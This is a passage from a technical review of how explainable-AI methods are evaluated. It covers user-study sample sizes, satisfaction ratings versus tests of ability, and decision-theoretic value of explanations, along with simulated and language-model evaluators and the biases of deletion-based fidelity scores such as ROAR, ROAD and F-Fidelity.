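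Professionals are harder to recruit. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists one study with 41 medical practitioners and another with nine air traffic controllers. Suh and colleagues found several evaluations with only two or three experts, and 13 of their 128 papers did not report the number of participants. Small studies still appear, such as *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), which tested an explanation tool on 20 people. It divided them by expertise and by how they received the explanations, leaving five in each group. Five people can reveal a confusing menu but are too few to show which version works better in general.

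Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and 2022. In these papers, 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size, and 68.2% drew conclusions that went well beyond the people studied, such as claims about "users" in general. They found no evidence that the papers with broader conclusions had larger samples.

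Suh and colleagues answer that researchers rely on machine-learning benchmarks even though these also contain human biases and may not match the intended use. This is a fair reply to the complaint about unrepresentative samples, but a weaker one to the complaint about cost, because thousands of researchers can reuse a benchmark, while a new explanation method usually needs new participants.

### Ratings that reward empty explanations

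Many studies ask participants whether they liked or understood an explanation. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others asked participants to choose between the new method and an obviously worse one. Such questions are easy to ask, but people may rate an explanation highly even if they learned nothing from it.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* by comparing "actionable" explanations, which gave participants information they could use in later cases, with "placebic" ones, which sound like reasons but add no information. The idea of placebic explanations comes from a 1970s experiment at a copying machine, in which people often accepted an empty reason for a small inconvenience.

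Participants decided when hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to get the largest total payout. They saw each person's marital status, age, lifespan and basic benefit. If the best age was 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The actionable explanation was that the person would live a long time and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments.

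Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 people online and divided them into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each one. The first group received no explanations, the second received placebic explanations, and the third received actionable ones. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

In the test, the average error per choice was 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 years after placebic ones and 2.87 years after none. Actionable explanations were significantly better than placebic ones, which were no more useful than no explanation. The advantage of actionable explanations over none was not statistically significant when measured by the size of the error (p = 0.07), but it was when measured by the bonus, which fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero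 at four years.

Participants were nevertheless equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were placebic or actionable, with average ratings equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This result supports the warning about ratings, but two of the three statements in the satisfaction measure were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and it is not very surprising that enjoyment didn't track learning.

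Participants also rated how well the practice had prepared them and how much the explanations had helped. Neither rating differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation, but the study could not show that they were equivalent. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings on both (correlations with error of −0.39 and −0.32). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that these ratings followed performance rather than the quality of the explanation. Participants had seen their test errors before they filled in the survey, so some may have judged the help by how well they had just done.

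The researchers wrote the explanations by hand for a calculator with known rules, and nearly all the participants were new to the subject. The effect may be larger or smaller for attributions of a trained model or for expert users. Shymanski and colleagues cite research indicating that experts' ratings may be more informative.

Recent studies still use ratings as their main results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated their understanding and trust with and without explanations written by a language model. On a five-point scale, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. We cannot tell from these ratings whether participants understood more or only felt they did. A comparison with placebic explanations would help, but Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies do not include one. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026)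 cites research in which people's ratings of a system's explainability correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

### Testing what people can do

Shymanski and colleagues recommend tests of ability alongside satisfaction ratings. Moshkovitz and colleagues go further and say that human evaluations should measure whether an explanation improves performance on a task, rather than whether users find it plausible, satisfying or faithful. They consider this especially important for generative models, whose explanations can sound coherent without reflecting what the model did.

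Ratings are still useful, since a loan officer who finds an explanation irritating may stop reading it. But they cannot support a claim that people understand the model. Tests of ability are better evidence of understanding, although success on a simplified task does not guarantee success on the real one. Taking a test can also make people's ratings more realistic. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after researchers tested it.

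Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers first show, for a particular task, that a formal score predicts how well people perform with the explanations. Researchers could then use the score as a cheaper substitute on that task, without running a new user study every time they adjust a method, though it would not completely replace tests with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim attached a similar condition to functionally-grounded evaluation in 2017.

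## The case for measuring how much an explanation improves a decision

Some researchers judge an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. If a bank gives its loan officers explanations to help them choose borrowers, the test is whether they choose better with the explanations than without them. A high fidelity score doesn't show that they do, and neither does an officer's feeling of understanding the model.

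Even a tested understanding of the model may not show whether an explanation improves a decision. Liao and colleagues point out that people who decide with an AI's help need to know when it is likely to be wrong, which forward simulation does not test. A loan officer could learn to predict every output of a credit model and still be unable to tell which outputs are mistakes.

Researchers who hold this view disagree about how much fidelity matters. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want explanations tested on specific tasks, still consider fidelity necessary in most cases. Guo, Ustun and Hullman do not require it in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves the average result of a decision.

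### Calculating what an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman begin by specifying the decision: the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines how each action turns out, the payoff for each outcome, and the information available to the person deciding. They then calculate the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with that information:

R(V) = E [max over a of E (u(a, s) | V)]

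V is the information, a is an action, s is the unknown fact and u(a, s) is the payoff. An ideal user knows how likely each possible value of s is given V and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is this user's expected payoff with V, and the value of the information is R(V) − R(∅), where ∅ means knowing nothing about the individual case.

Suppose a loan officer has 100 applications to decide. An approved loan earns the bank $1,000 if the applicant repays and loses it $4,000 if the applicant defaults. A refusal earns nothing. Of the 60 applicants with no past late payments, 6 would default. Of the 40 with late payments, 12 would default. Nothing else in the applications helps predict default.

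| Policy | Result for the 60 without late payments | Result for the 40 with late payments | Average per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | $30,000 | −$20,000 | $100 |
| Approve only those without late payments | $30,000 | $0 | $300 |

An ideal officer who didn't read the applications would approve everyone and earn $100 per application. If she read them, she would earn $300, so the information in them is worth $200.

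Now suppose the bank adds an AI model that uses only the record of late payments. It predicts a default risk of 10% for applicants without late payments and 30% for those with them; the average is 18%. A feature attribution therefore gives the record −8 points in the first case and +12 in the second. The attribution describes the model perfectly, but the ideal officer earns $300 with or without it. If she could not see the application, the attribution would be worth $200, because she could infer from it whether the applicant had paid late.

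Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this in general. If a method computes an explanation from the input and the model's prediction, the explanation cannot help an ideal user who already has both. The prediction is also redundant for an ideal user who has all the model's inputs. Anyone who offers an explanation or a prediction to a user who already has this information therefore assumes that the user is not ideal.

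Real users fall short in at least two ways. They may take in the information imperfectly, like an officer who misses the late payments on page 12 of an application. An explanation that puts those payments at the top of the screen could help her. Users may also know the risks but fail to choose the best action.

Suppose one officer normally approves everyone and earns an average of $100 per application. After seeing the attributions, she refuses half of the applicants with late payments. If those she refuses are typical of the group, her average rises to $200. Her colleague already refuses everyone with late payments and earns $300 with or without the attributions. The same explanation, with perfect fidelity, therefore adds $100 per application for the first officer but doesn't change her colleague's earnings.

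### Comparing real users with the limit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman give names to three quantities in this example:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from the information about each case, here $200.
- The *human-complementary value* is how much of that gain remains after an ideal user has learned everything that people's unaided decisions reveal. It is $200 for the officer who approves everyone and $0 for her colleague.
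- The *behavioral value* is the change in payoff when real people receive the explanation, here $100 and $0. Researchers estimate it with a randomised experiment.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation method, because it depends only on the decision. If it is small, no explanation can help a sensible user much, and researchers can look for a better task before recruiting participants. Estimating the human-complementary value requires a pilot study in which people decide without explanations.

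Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, which left plenty of room for explanations to help. LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and none of the four kinds raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study, though Guo, Ustun and Hullman made the calculation only afterwards.

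In the hotel experiment, however, heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so people may have followed the AI more often because its answer came with what looked like a reason. Better decisions are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

The limit can also help show why people fall short of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss) from the loss from following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The loan officer in an earlier example made six mistakes, because she followed the AI on its three wrong recommendations and rejected three of its seven right ones. If she had first disagreed with all ten, and the applications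 showed which were right, an ideal user would also have followed seven, so all six mistakes would be discrimination loss. Telling her the AI's overall accuracy would not fix them. An officer who followed all ten would make three mistakes, which are reliance loss because nobody who always follows the AI could do better.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, used this approach to design an explanation. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of each house's six features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that an AI trained on all six had information that participants could not easily use. Some participants saw SHAP values for the prediction, while others also saw highlights on the features that supplied information missing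 from people's unaided guesses.

With this AI, the average error fell by 6.9 percentage points with the highlights, 5.9 with plain SHAP and 6.0 with no explanation. The highlights did not change how the SHAP values were calculated, so a fidelity score for those values would not have predicted the improvement. The highlights did not help with a second AI, which lacked the two disguised features. The error fell by 5.3 points with highlights, compared with an average of 6.0 across all of that AI's conditions. Guo and colleagues built the AI's advantage into the task and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

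### What the calculation requires

Researchers need a payoff before they can calculate any of this, and people may disagree about what it should be. A doctor may consider a missed disease worse in a young patient than in an old one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation for a wide range of payoffs and reporting the worst case.

They also need cases with known outcomes. If every case is a different photograph, an "ideal user" who had memorised the data would appear to decide perfectly. To avoid this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar cases and check the results on held-out cases. The estimated limit then depends partly on the grouping.

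Some explanations have a purpose other than improving a decision. A rejected applicant, for example, is entitled to the true reasons even if knowing them does not change what the applicant does next.

### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's recommendation.

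Their main example is a maze. An AI says that a path to the exit exists, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the user must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, if an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can check the answer by reading one sentence.

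Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlights look reasonable, and the user has to read the rest of the review to learn that it ends by calling the film terrible. An odd-looking explanation doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because a model can give the right answer for a bad reason. A user who rejects the answer may be wrong, and still has to solve the problem.

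An AI whose answers are easy to check can help even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

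On this view, fidelity matters little for a single decision. A correct path through a maze is useful even if the AI found it another way. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model is faithful but impractical to check. Fok and Weld limit the argument to decisions about individual cases and accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model.

People cannot verify many decisions when they make them. Two applicants can submit identical loan applications, and one may repay while the other defaults, but no explanation of the application could reveal which. Even in the maze, someone who sees that a path crosses a wall learns only that this path fails, since another might work.

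Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that verification is necessary. A warning that a model is often unreliable does not verify any particular answer, but it could lead a doctor to rely more on what she knows about the patient and so make a better decision. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, which narrows the disagreement. But if any evidence about whether the AI is right counts as partial verification, their claim becomes hard to disprove.

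### Simulated users

Measuring real decisions requires participants, so some researchers first test explanations on a simulated user. Chen, Li and colleagues proposed this as a step between fidelity scores and user studies in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). They imagine an engineer who suspects that an image model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. Researchers could train models on some datasets in which rackets and people usually appear together and others in which they do not, then find out which models rely on the person. They would then check whether explanations give the person more weight in those models. Because a simple scoring rule replaces the engineer, a failure would suggest a problem with the explanations rather than with how someone read them.

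Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, used a trained algorithm as the simulated user. Their method, SimEvals, has three steps:

1. Turn the user's task into a set of questions. Each question contains what a participant would see, such as a record and its explanation, together with the right answer.
2. Train an algorithm to answer the questions.
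3. Test it on new questions, then compare its accuracy with different kinds of explanation.

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks. The first was forward simulation. In the second, a counterfactual task, the algorithm predicted whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the third, it judged whether a model's training data contained an error in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages. The researchers compared the algorithm's forward simulation results with those of people in an earlier study. For each of the other two tasks, they recruited 80 people online, 20 per condition.

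| Task | Information provided | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (a rule that supports the prediction) | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM (a model that adds up separate feature effects) | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
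| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

The algorithm's figures are for 1,000 training questions in the first two tasks and 1,000 records per question in the third. The large differences between methods are similar for the algorithm and for people. In both cases, LIME was best for the counterfactual task and much worse than SHAP for finding the data error. No single method was best for every task, which is a good reason to evaluate explanations for a particular use.

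Smaller differences are less reliable. In the counterfactual task, the algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse on average, though not significantly. Some people may have assumed that a positive SHAP value means increasing the feature raises the output, which is not always true. The algorithm learns how to use the values from the correct answers, so it would soon stop making that mistake. SimEvals therefore tests whether an explanation contains useful information, but people may still misread it.

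These results are compatible with the proof that explanations cannot help an ideal user, who already knows everything about how the model and the outcome depend on the input. In the counterfactual task, the questions concerned different models, so an explanation could give the algorithm new information about the model it was being asked about.

A follow-up, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), compared SimEvals with an existing user study on fraud detection. Neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. This is only weak support for SimEvals, because the samples were small and two insensitive tests could easily both find no difference.

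Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace people. Rong and colleagues agree that replacing people is not yet practical, because cognitive biases also affect human decisions. They suggest including models of human thinking to make simulations more realistic.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a language model to rate explanations. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate them from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, fidelity and actionability (how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step). The model gave its ratings in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

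To check the ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 people to rate explanations of a single prediction about whether a telephone customer would cancel. The main comparison used four text explanations. They averaged the ratings of each explanation on each quality, which gave 32 pairs of human and AI scores with a rank correlation of 0.693.

That figure doesn't show that the language model can predict which explanation people will prefer. If people and the model both rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the 32 pairs of ratings will be correlated even if people and the model rank the explanations differently on clarity. For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability. These figures are very uncertain because there were only four explanations, but actionability is the quality closest to improving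 a decision, and the model's ranking on it was almost the reverse of people's.

The language model's fidelity ratings are also hard to interpret. They correlated at only −0.13 with a deletion-type fidelity score, but at 0.66 to 0.75 with three measures of stability. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that the link with stability may arise partly because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. The prompt named the explanation method, so the language model could have been rating SHAP's reputation. It saw the prediction and the explanation but could not query the model being explained, so it was no better placed than a human participant to judge fidelity.

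Even if a language model's ratings agreed perfectly with people's, that would show only that the model can predict how people rate explanations. Shymanski and colleagues found that people can be equally satisfied with explanations that teach them different amounts. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using the model's ratings for large-scale screening, followed by studies with people. Such ratings could save the cost of a questionnaire, but researchers would still have to find out whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

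A language model can also do the user's task instead of rating the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman asked Qwen3-14B to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. They gave it between one and five of that model's most important internal features as an explanation. Five features raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, though three already contained nearly all the information an ideal user could have extracted. This test measures performance rather than opinion, but a human auditor might use the same features better or worse.

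## Do fidelity scores measure fidelity?

Most fidelity scores depend on removing features from the input. The altered input may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may not measure true fidelity.

### Why removing features can mislead

Suppose a researcher tests an explanation of a refused loan by setting the amount requested to zero and leaving the 48-month term unchanged. Nobody applies for a loan of zero, so the training data contain no such case. The model will still produce a risk score for this out-of-distribution input, but it wasn't trained to score such inputs sensibly. If the score changes sharply, the amount may have mattered in the original decision, or the score may have changed only because the input is unlike the training data.

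*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs from ImageNet. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so much of the useful information had survived in the remaining tenth of the pixels. The original network could not use it because it had not been trained on photographs like these.

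A deletion test cannot separate the two causes. In Hooker and colleagues' tests without retraining, accuracy fell steeply for all three basic attribution methods they tried, but it also fell steeply for random removal. A steep drop was therefore weak evidence for any of the methods.

### Retraining after removal

Their remedy is called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
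2. Replace the top-ranked pixels of each image with the average colour, making separate versions for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered set of training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the heatmap marked the pixels that carry the information. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 attribution methods, counting variants, on three image collections. They trained five networks for every combination of method, collection and removal level, or 1,350 in all.

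Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than removing pixels at random, and usually did worse. An edge detector, which ignores the model, did at least as well as these methods. Averaging the heatmaps of noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. They left the question of why this helped for future work.

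ROAR avoids strange inputs by retraining, so it measures the accuracy of new networks while the heatmaps describe the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the result is still informative. If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. In the earlier example of a lender's dataset with both annual and monthly income, a retrained model can use the monthly figure instead, and an explanation that correctly named the annual one would get no credit under ROAR.

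An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows that the two questions can have very different answers. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they tested the worst ranking they could construct, which put the 12 uninformative features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed those features without retraining, so the ranking looked good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until they reached the four informative features.

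The test without retraining was the better guide to what this model used, although they present its result as the mistake that ROAR corrects. All 16 features in their data share a source of noise, and only four also carry signal. A least-squares model gives weight to the other 12 because this cancels the noise in those four. The original model therefore relied on the signal-free features, and removing them spoiled its predictions. ROAR did correctly identify which features hold information about the label.

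### Leakage through the shape of the mask

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the researcher blanks out pixels on that side. The retrained network can no longer use the object, but it can use the location of the blanked-out pixels. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good heatmap a bad score.

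To find out how much the holes reveal in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels a heatmap had selected. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

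They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. The left side is how much the altered image reveals about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is how much the altered image adds when the mask is already known, and this is what the test should measure. The second is how much the mask alone reveals about the class. The third term offsets the second, but it disappears when a network can work out the mask from the altered image, which is easy if every missing pixel has the same colour.

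Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), therefore makes the missing pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little random noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all of them together.

The new filling made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour (a correlation of −0.01), but the new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, which had been among the worst methods in one order and the best in the other, now came first in both.

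Retraining also became nearly unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15 with a fixed colour. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD also tests the original model rather than a retrained one.

Two tests can agree because they share a bias, so consistent results aren't necessarily accurate. All eight methods were also versions of only two, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Rong and colleagues add that some disagreement between the two orders may be justified, because a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones.

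### A bias towards blurry heatmaps

ROAR and ROAD seem to share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing pixels scattered at random with removing a single random rectangle of the same total area. They applied ROAR to photographs of 200 bird species. When half of the pixels were removed, accuracy was 71% if the pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a rectangle. When 90% were removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. ROAR would therefore rank the rectangle far higher, even though neither method uses any information about the network. This may be why the methods that removed whole objects did so well in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

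Song and colleagues then blurred heatmaps from several attribution methods before running the tests. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model. They made 81 comparisons for each test, covering three image collections, three removal levels and nine kinds of heatmap, including random and edge-detector ones. A standard Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, although some improvements were small. Grad-CAM was the main exception, probably because its heatmaps are already blurry. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) contains an earlier hint of this effect. There, smoothing one method's heatmaps brought its ROAR result up to the level of two methods with smoother heatmaps.

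Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap can score better after losing all its information about the model. In their example, the input is two coin flips and the correct label is the first one. The original explanation names the first coin half of the time and the second coin the other half, depending on the model being explained. A fixed explanation that always names the first coin reveals nothing about the model, because it is the same for every model. But it gets the better ROAR score, because ROAR then always removes the coin that determines the label.

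The blurring experiment is slightly weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because blurring could make a noisy heatmap more accurate by averaging out its errors. Similarly, the average of ten noisy thermometer readings contains no more information than the readings themselves, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than any one of them. Averaging can't explain the difference between scattered pixels and rectangles, which is the stronger evidence of bias. All of the evidence comes from images, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a loan application, whose columns have no spatial arrangement.

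### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, try to keep inputs familiar to the model without letting it learn from the explanations. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a copy of the model and train it a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a chosen share of each input.
2. Select the features that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Remove a random portion of them, never exceeding the share used in the first step.
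4. Record how much the copy's accuracy falls. A larger fall is better.

For example, suppose the extra training removed at most 10% of the pixels in a 1,000-pixel image. If the explanation marks 400 pixels and the researcher plans to remove half of them, the limit reduces the number removed from 200 to 100. A companion score measures the fall after removing some of the features that the explanation ranks low, and a smaller fall is better for that score.

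The missing parts in the first step are random, so their shape contains no information about the class. The same copy of the model can also be used for every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each. The copy differs from the original model but should be much closer to it than a network trained from scratch.

To test their score against a known correct ranking, Zheng and colleagues made six versions of a reasonable explanation, replacing more of it with noise each time, from 0% to 100%. A good score should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the results of removing important features from two collections of images, where 1 means the correct order and −1 means exactly the reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier score that removes random portions in the same way but skips the extra training.

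| Images and explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In two of the four rows, ROAR mostly preferred the noisier heatmaps. A bias towards blurry heatmaps would produce the opposite result, since noise breaks up Grad-CAM's smooth regions. Leakage could explain the preference, because a compact hole in the shape of the object reveals the class, unlike scattered holes. The two biases may well affect ROAR scores in opposite directions, in which case nobody can correct a score without knowing which bias is stronger for the images in question.

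On two language datasets, the plain score did as well as F-Fidelity and ranked the noisy versions almost perfectly, apparently because the models stayed accurate when words were missing. Zheng and colleagues suggest first checking how much a model's accuracy falls when random parts of its input are missing, and using the plain score if the fall is small.

Their test sets a fairly easy task, which is to distinguish an explanation from a noisier copy of itself. Researchers usually want to know something much harder to determine, such as whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients gives the more faithful account of a prediction. Although a score that fails the test is clearly unsuitable, passing it doesn't guarantee that the score can make these harder comparisons.

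### Whether the scores agree with each other

If several scores measure the same thing, they should give similar results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods for checking this from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether different examiners and different tests give a person consistent marks. They treated each image as an examiner and asked three things of a fidelity score:

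- Does it rank the attribution methods in the same order on every image?
- Do the results of different methods rise and fall together from one image to the next?
- Does it agree with other fidelity scores about the same method?

They applied these checks to deletion curves and to a correlation score that removes one pixel at a time, using a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The scores could be unreliable on individual images and did not appear to measure the same property. Details such as whether a removed pixel was replaced with the average colour or a random one also affected the scores significantly.

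This early study used one network, but its distinction between a method and a single explanation still matters. An attribution method can have the best average score over thousands of images and still do badly on many of them. A refused applicant receives one explanation, and the method's average score does little to show that this explanation is accurate.

The later results in *DocXEval* are more encouraging. The paper compared nine fidelity scores using 13 attribution methods, four models and eight collections of documents. Five of the scores, including AOPC, sufficiency and the correlation score from Bhatt and colleagues, ranked the methods very similarly. Sensitivity-n's rankings correlated moderately with theirs, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

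Infidelity and a score called monotonicity did not correlate with any of the other scores. Monotonicity checks whether the output moves steadily in one direction as a researcher changes features in order of importance. An explanation passes or fails, and even a tiny reversal makes it fail, so nearly every explanation failed. Infidelity gave almost the same value to 11 of the 13 methods. *DocXEval* concludes that both scores are unreliable for this purpose.

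That conclusion applies to only one version of infidelity. *DocXEval* computed it by adding random noise to the inputs, while the scores that agreed with each other were computed by replacing features with a baseline. Changing the perturbation can change which explanation has the lowest infidelity, as in the three-feature model earlier, so a version that removed whole words might have agreed better with them.

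The agreement among the other scores is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all used the same baselines and feature groups. If a baseline made the documents unlike the model's training data, it would have affected all of these scores in similar ways. The attribution methods used these baselines too. Occlusion, which ranked highest for fidelity, works in much the same way as most of the scores.

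For each type of input, *DocXEval* sensibly tried several baselines on randomly chosen features and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least. Its researchers reasoned that every baseline removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the altered inputs being unusual for the model. This check takes little compute and requires no retraining. But a baseline could also do less damage because it removes less information, as a light blur would.

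### Testing scores on models with known answers

Agreement can't show that a score is right, so some researchers test the scores themselves. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* introduced MetaQuantus, a toolkit that checks whether a score stays steady under minor noise and responds when something disrupts the explanation or the model. These are useful minimum requirements, although a score could meet both and still measure the wrong thing.

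A more direct test needs a model whose important features are known in advance. Training a model on artificial data with a planted rule doesn't guarantee that the model uses the rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Scoring explanations against the planted rule would have penalised one that correctly ignored the centre.

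Zhang and colleagues therefore built a network and set every weight by hand. The network receives an image with patches of several colours, counts the pixels of each colour and outputs the most common one. To detect a colour, it uses three units, one each for the red, green and blue values, that output 1 only if their value matches exactly. It adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative result with 0, so the result is 1 only if all three values match. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. Every pixel in the patches matters equally.

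They also made a second version that behaves erratically when it meets a colour outside the design, as a trained network might on unfamiliar inputs. This allowed them to isolate the out-of-distribution problem. They ranked attribution methods by how well their heatmaps matched the known answer, and compared this with the rankings from three fidelity scores:

| Score | Correlation with the correct ranking, ordinary version | Correlation with the correct ranking, erratic version |
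|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the model behaved erratically on unfamiliar inputs, all three scores became less accurate, and insertion became useless. Even when the model behaved predictably, insertion and deletion were only moderately good guides to which explanation method was right, although the task was about as simple as image classification can be.

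*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests five explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models that add up separate pieces, each depending on only a few features. The exact contribution of each piece is therefore known. If a piece depends on two features together, the paper adds the explanation's numbers for both features and compares the total with that piece's contribution. The tests cover 2,000 artificial formulas and models trained on real data.

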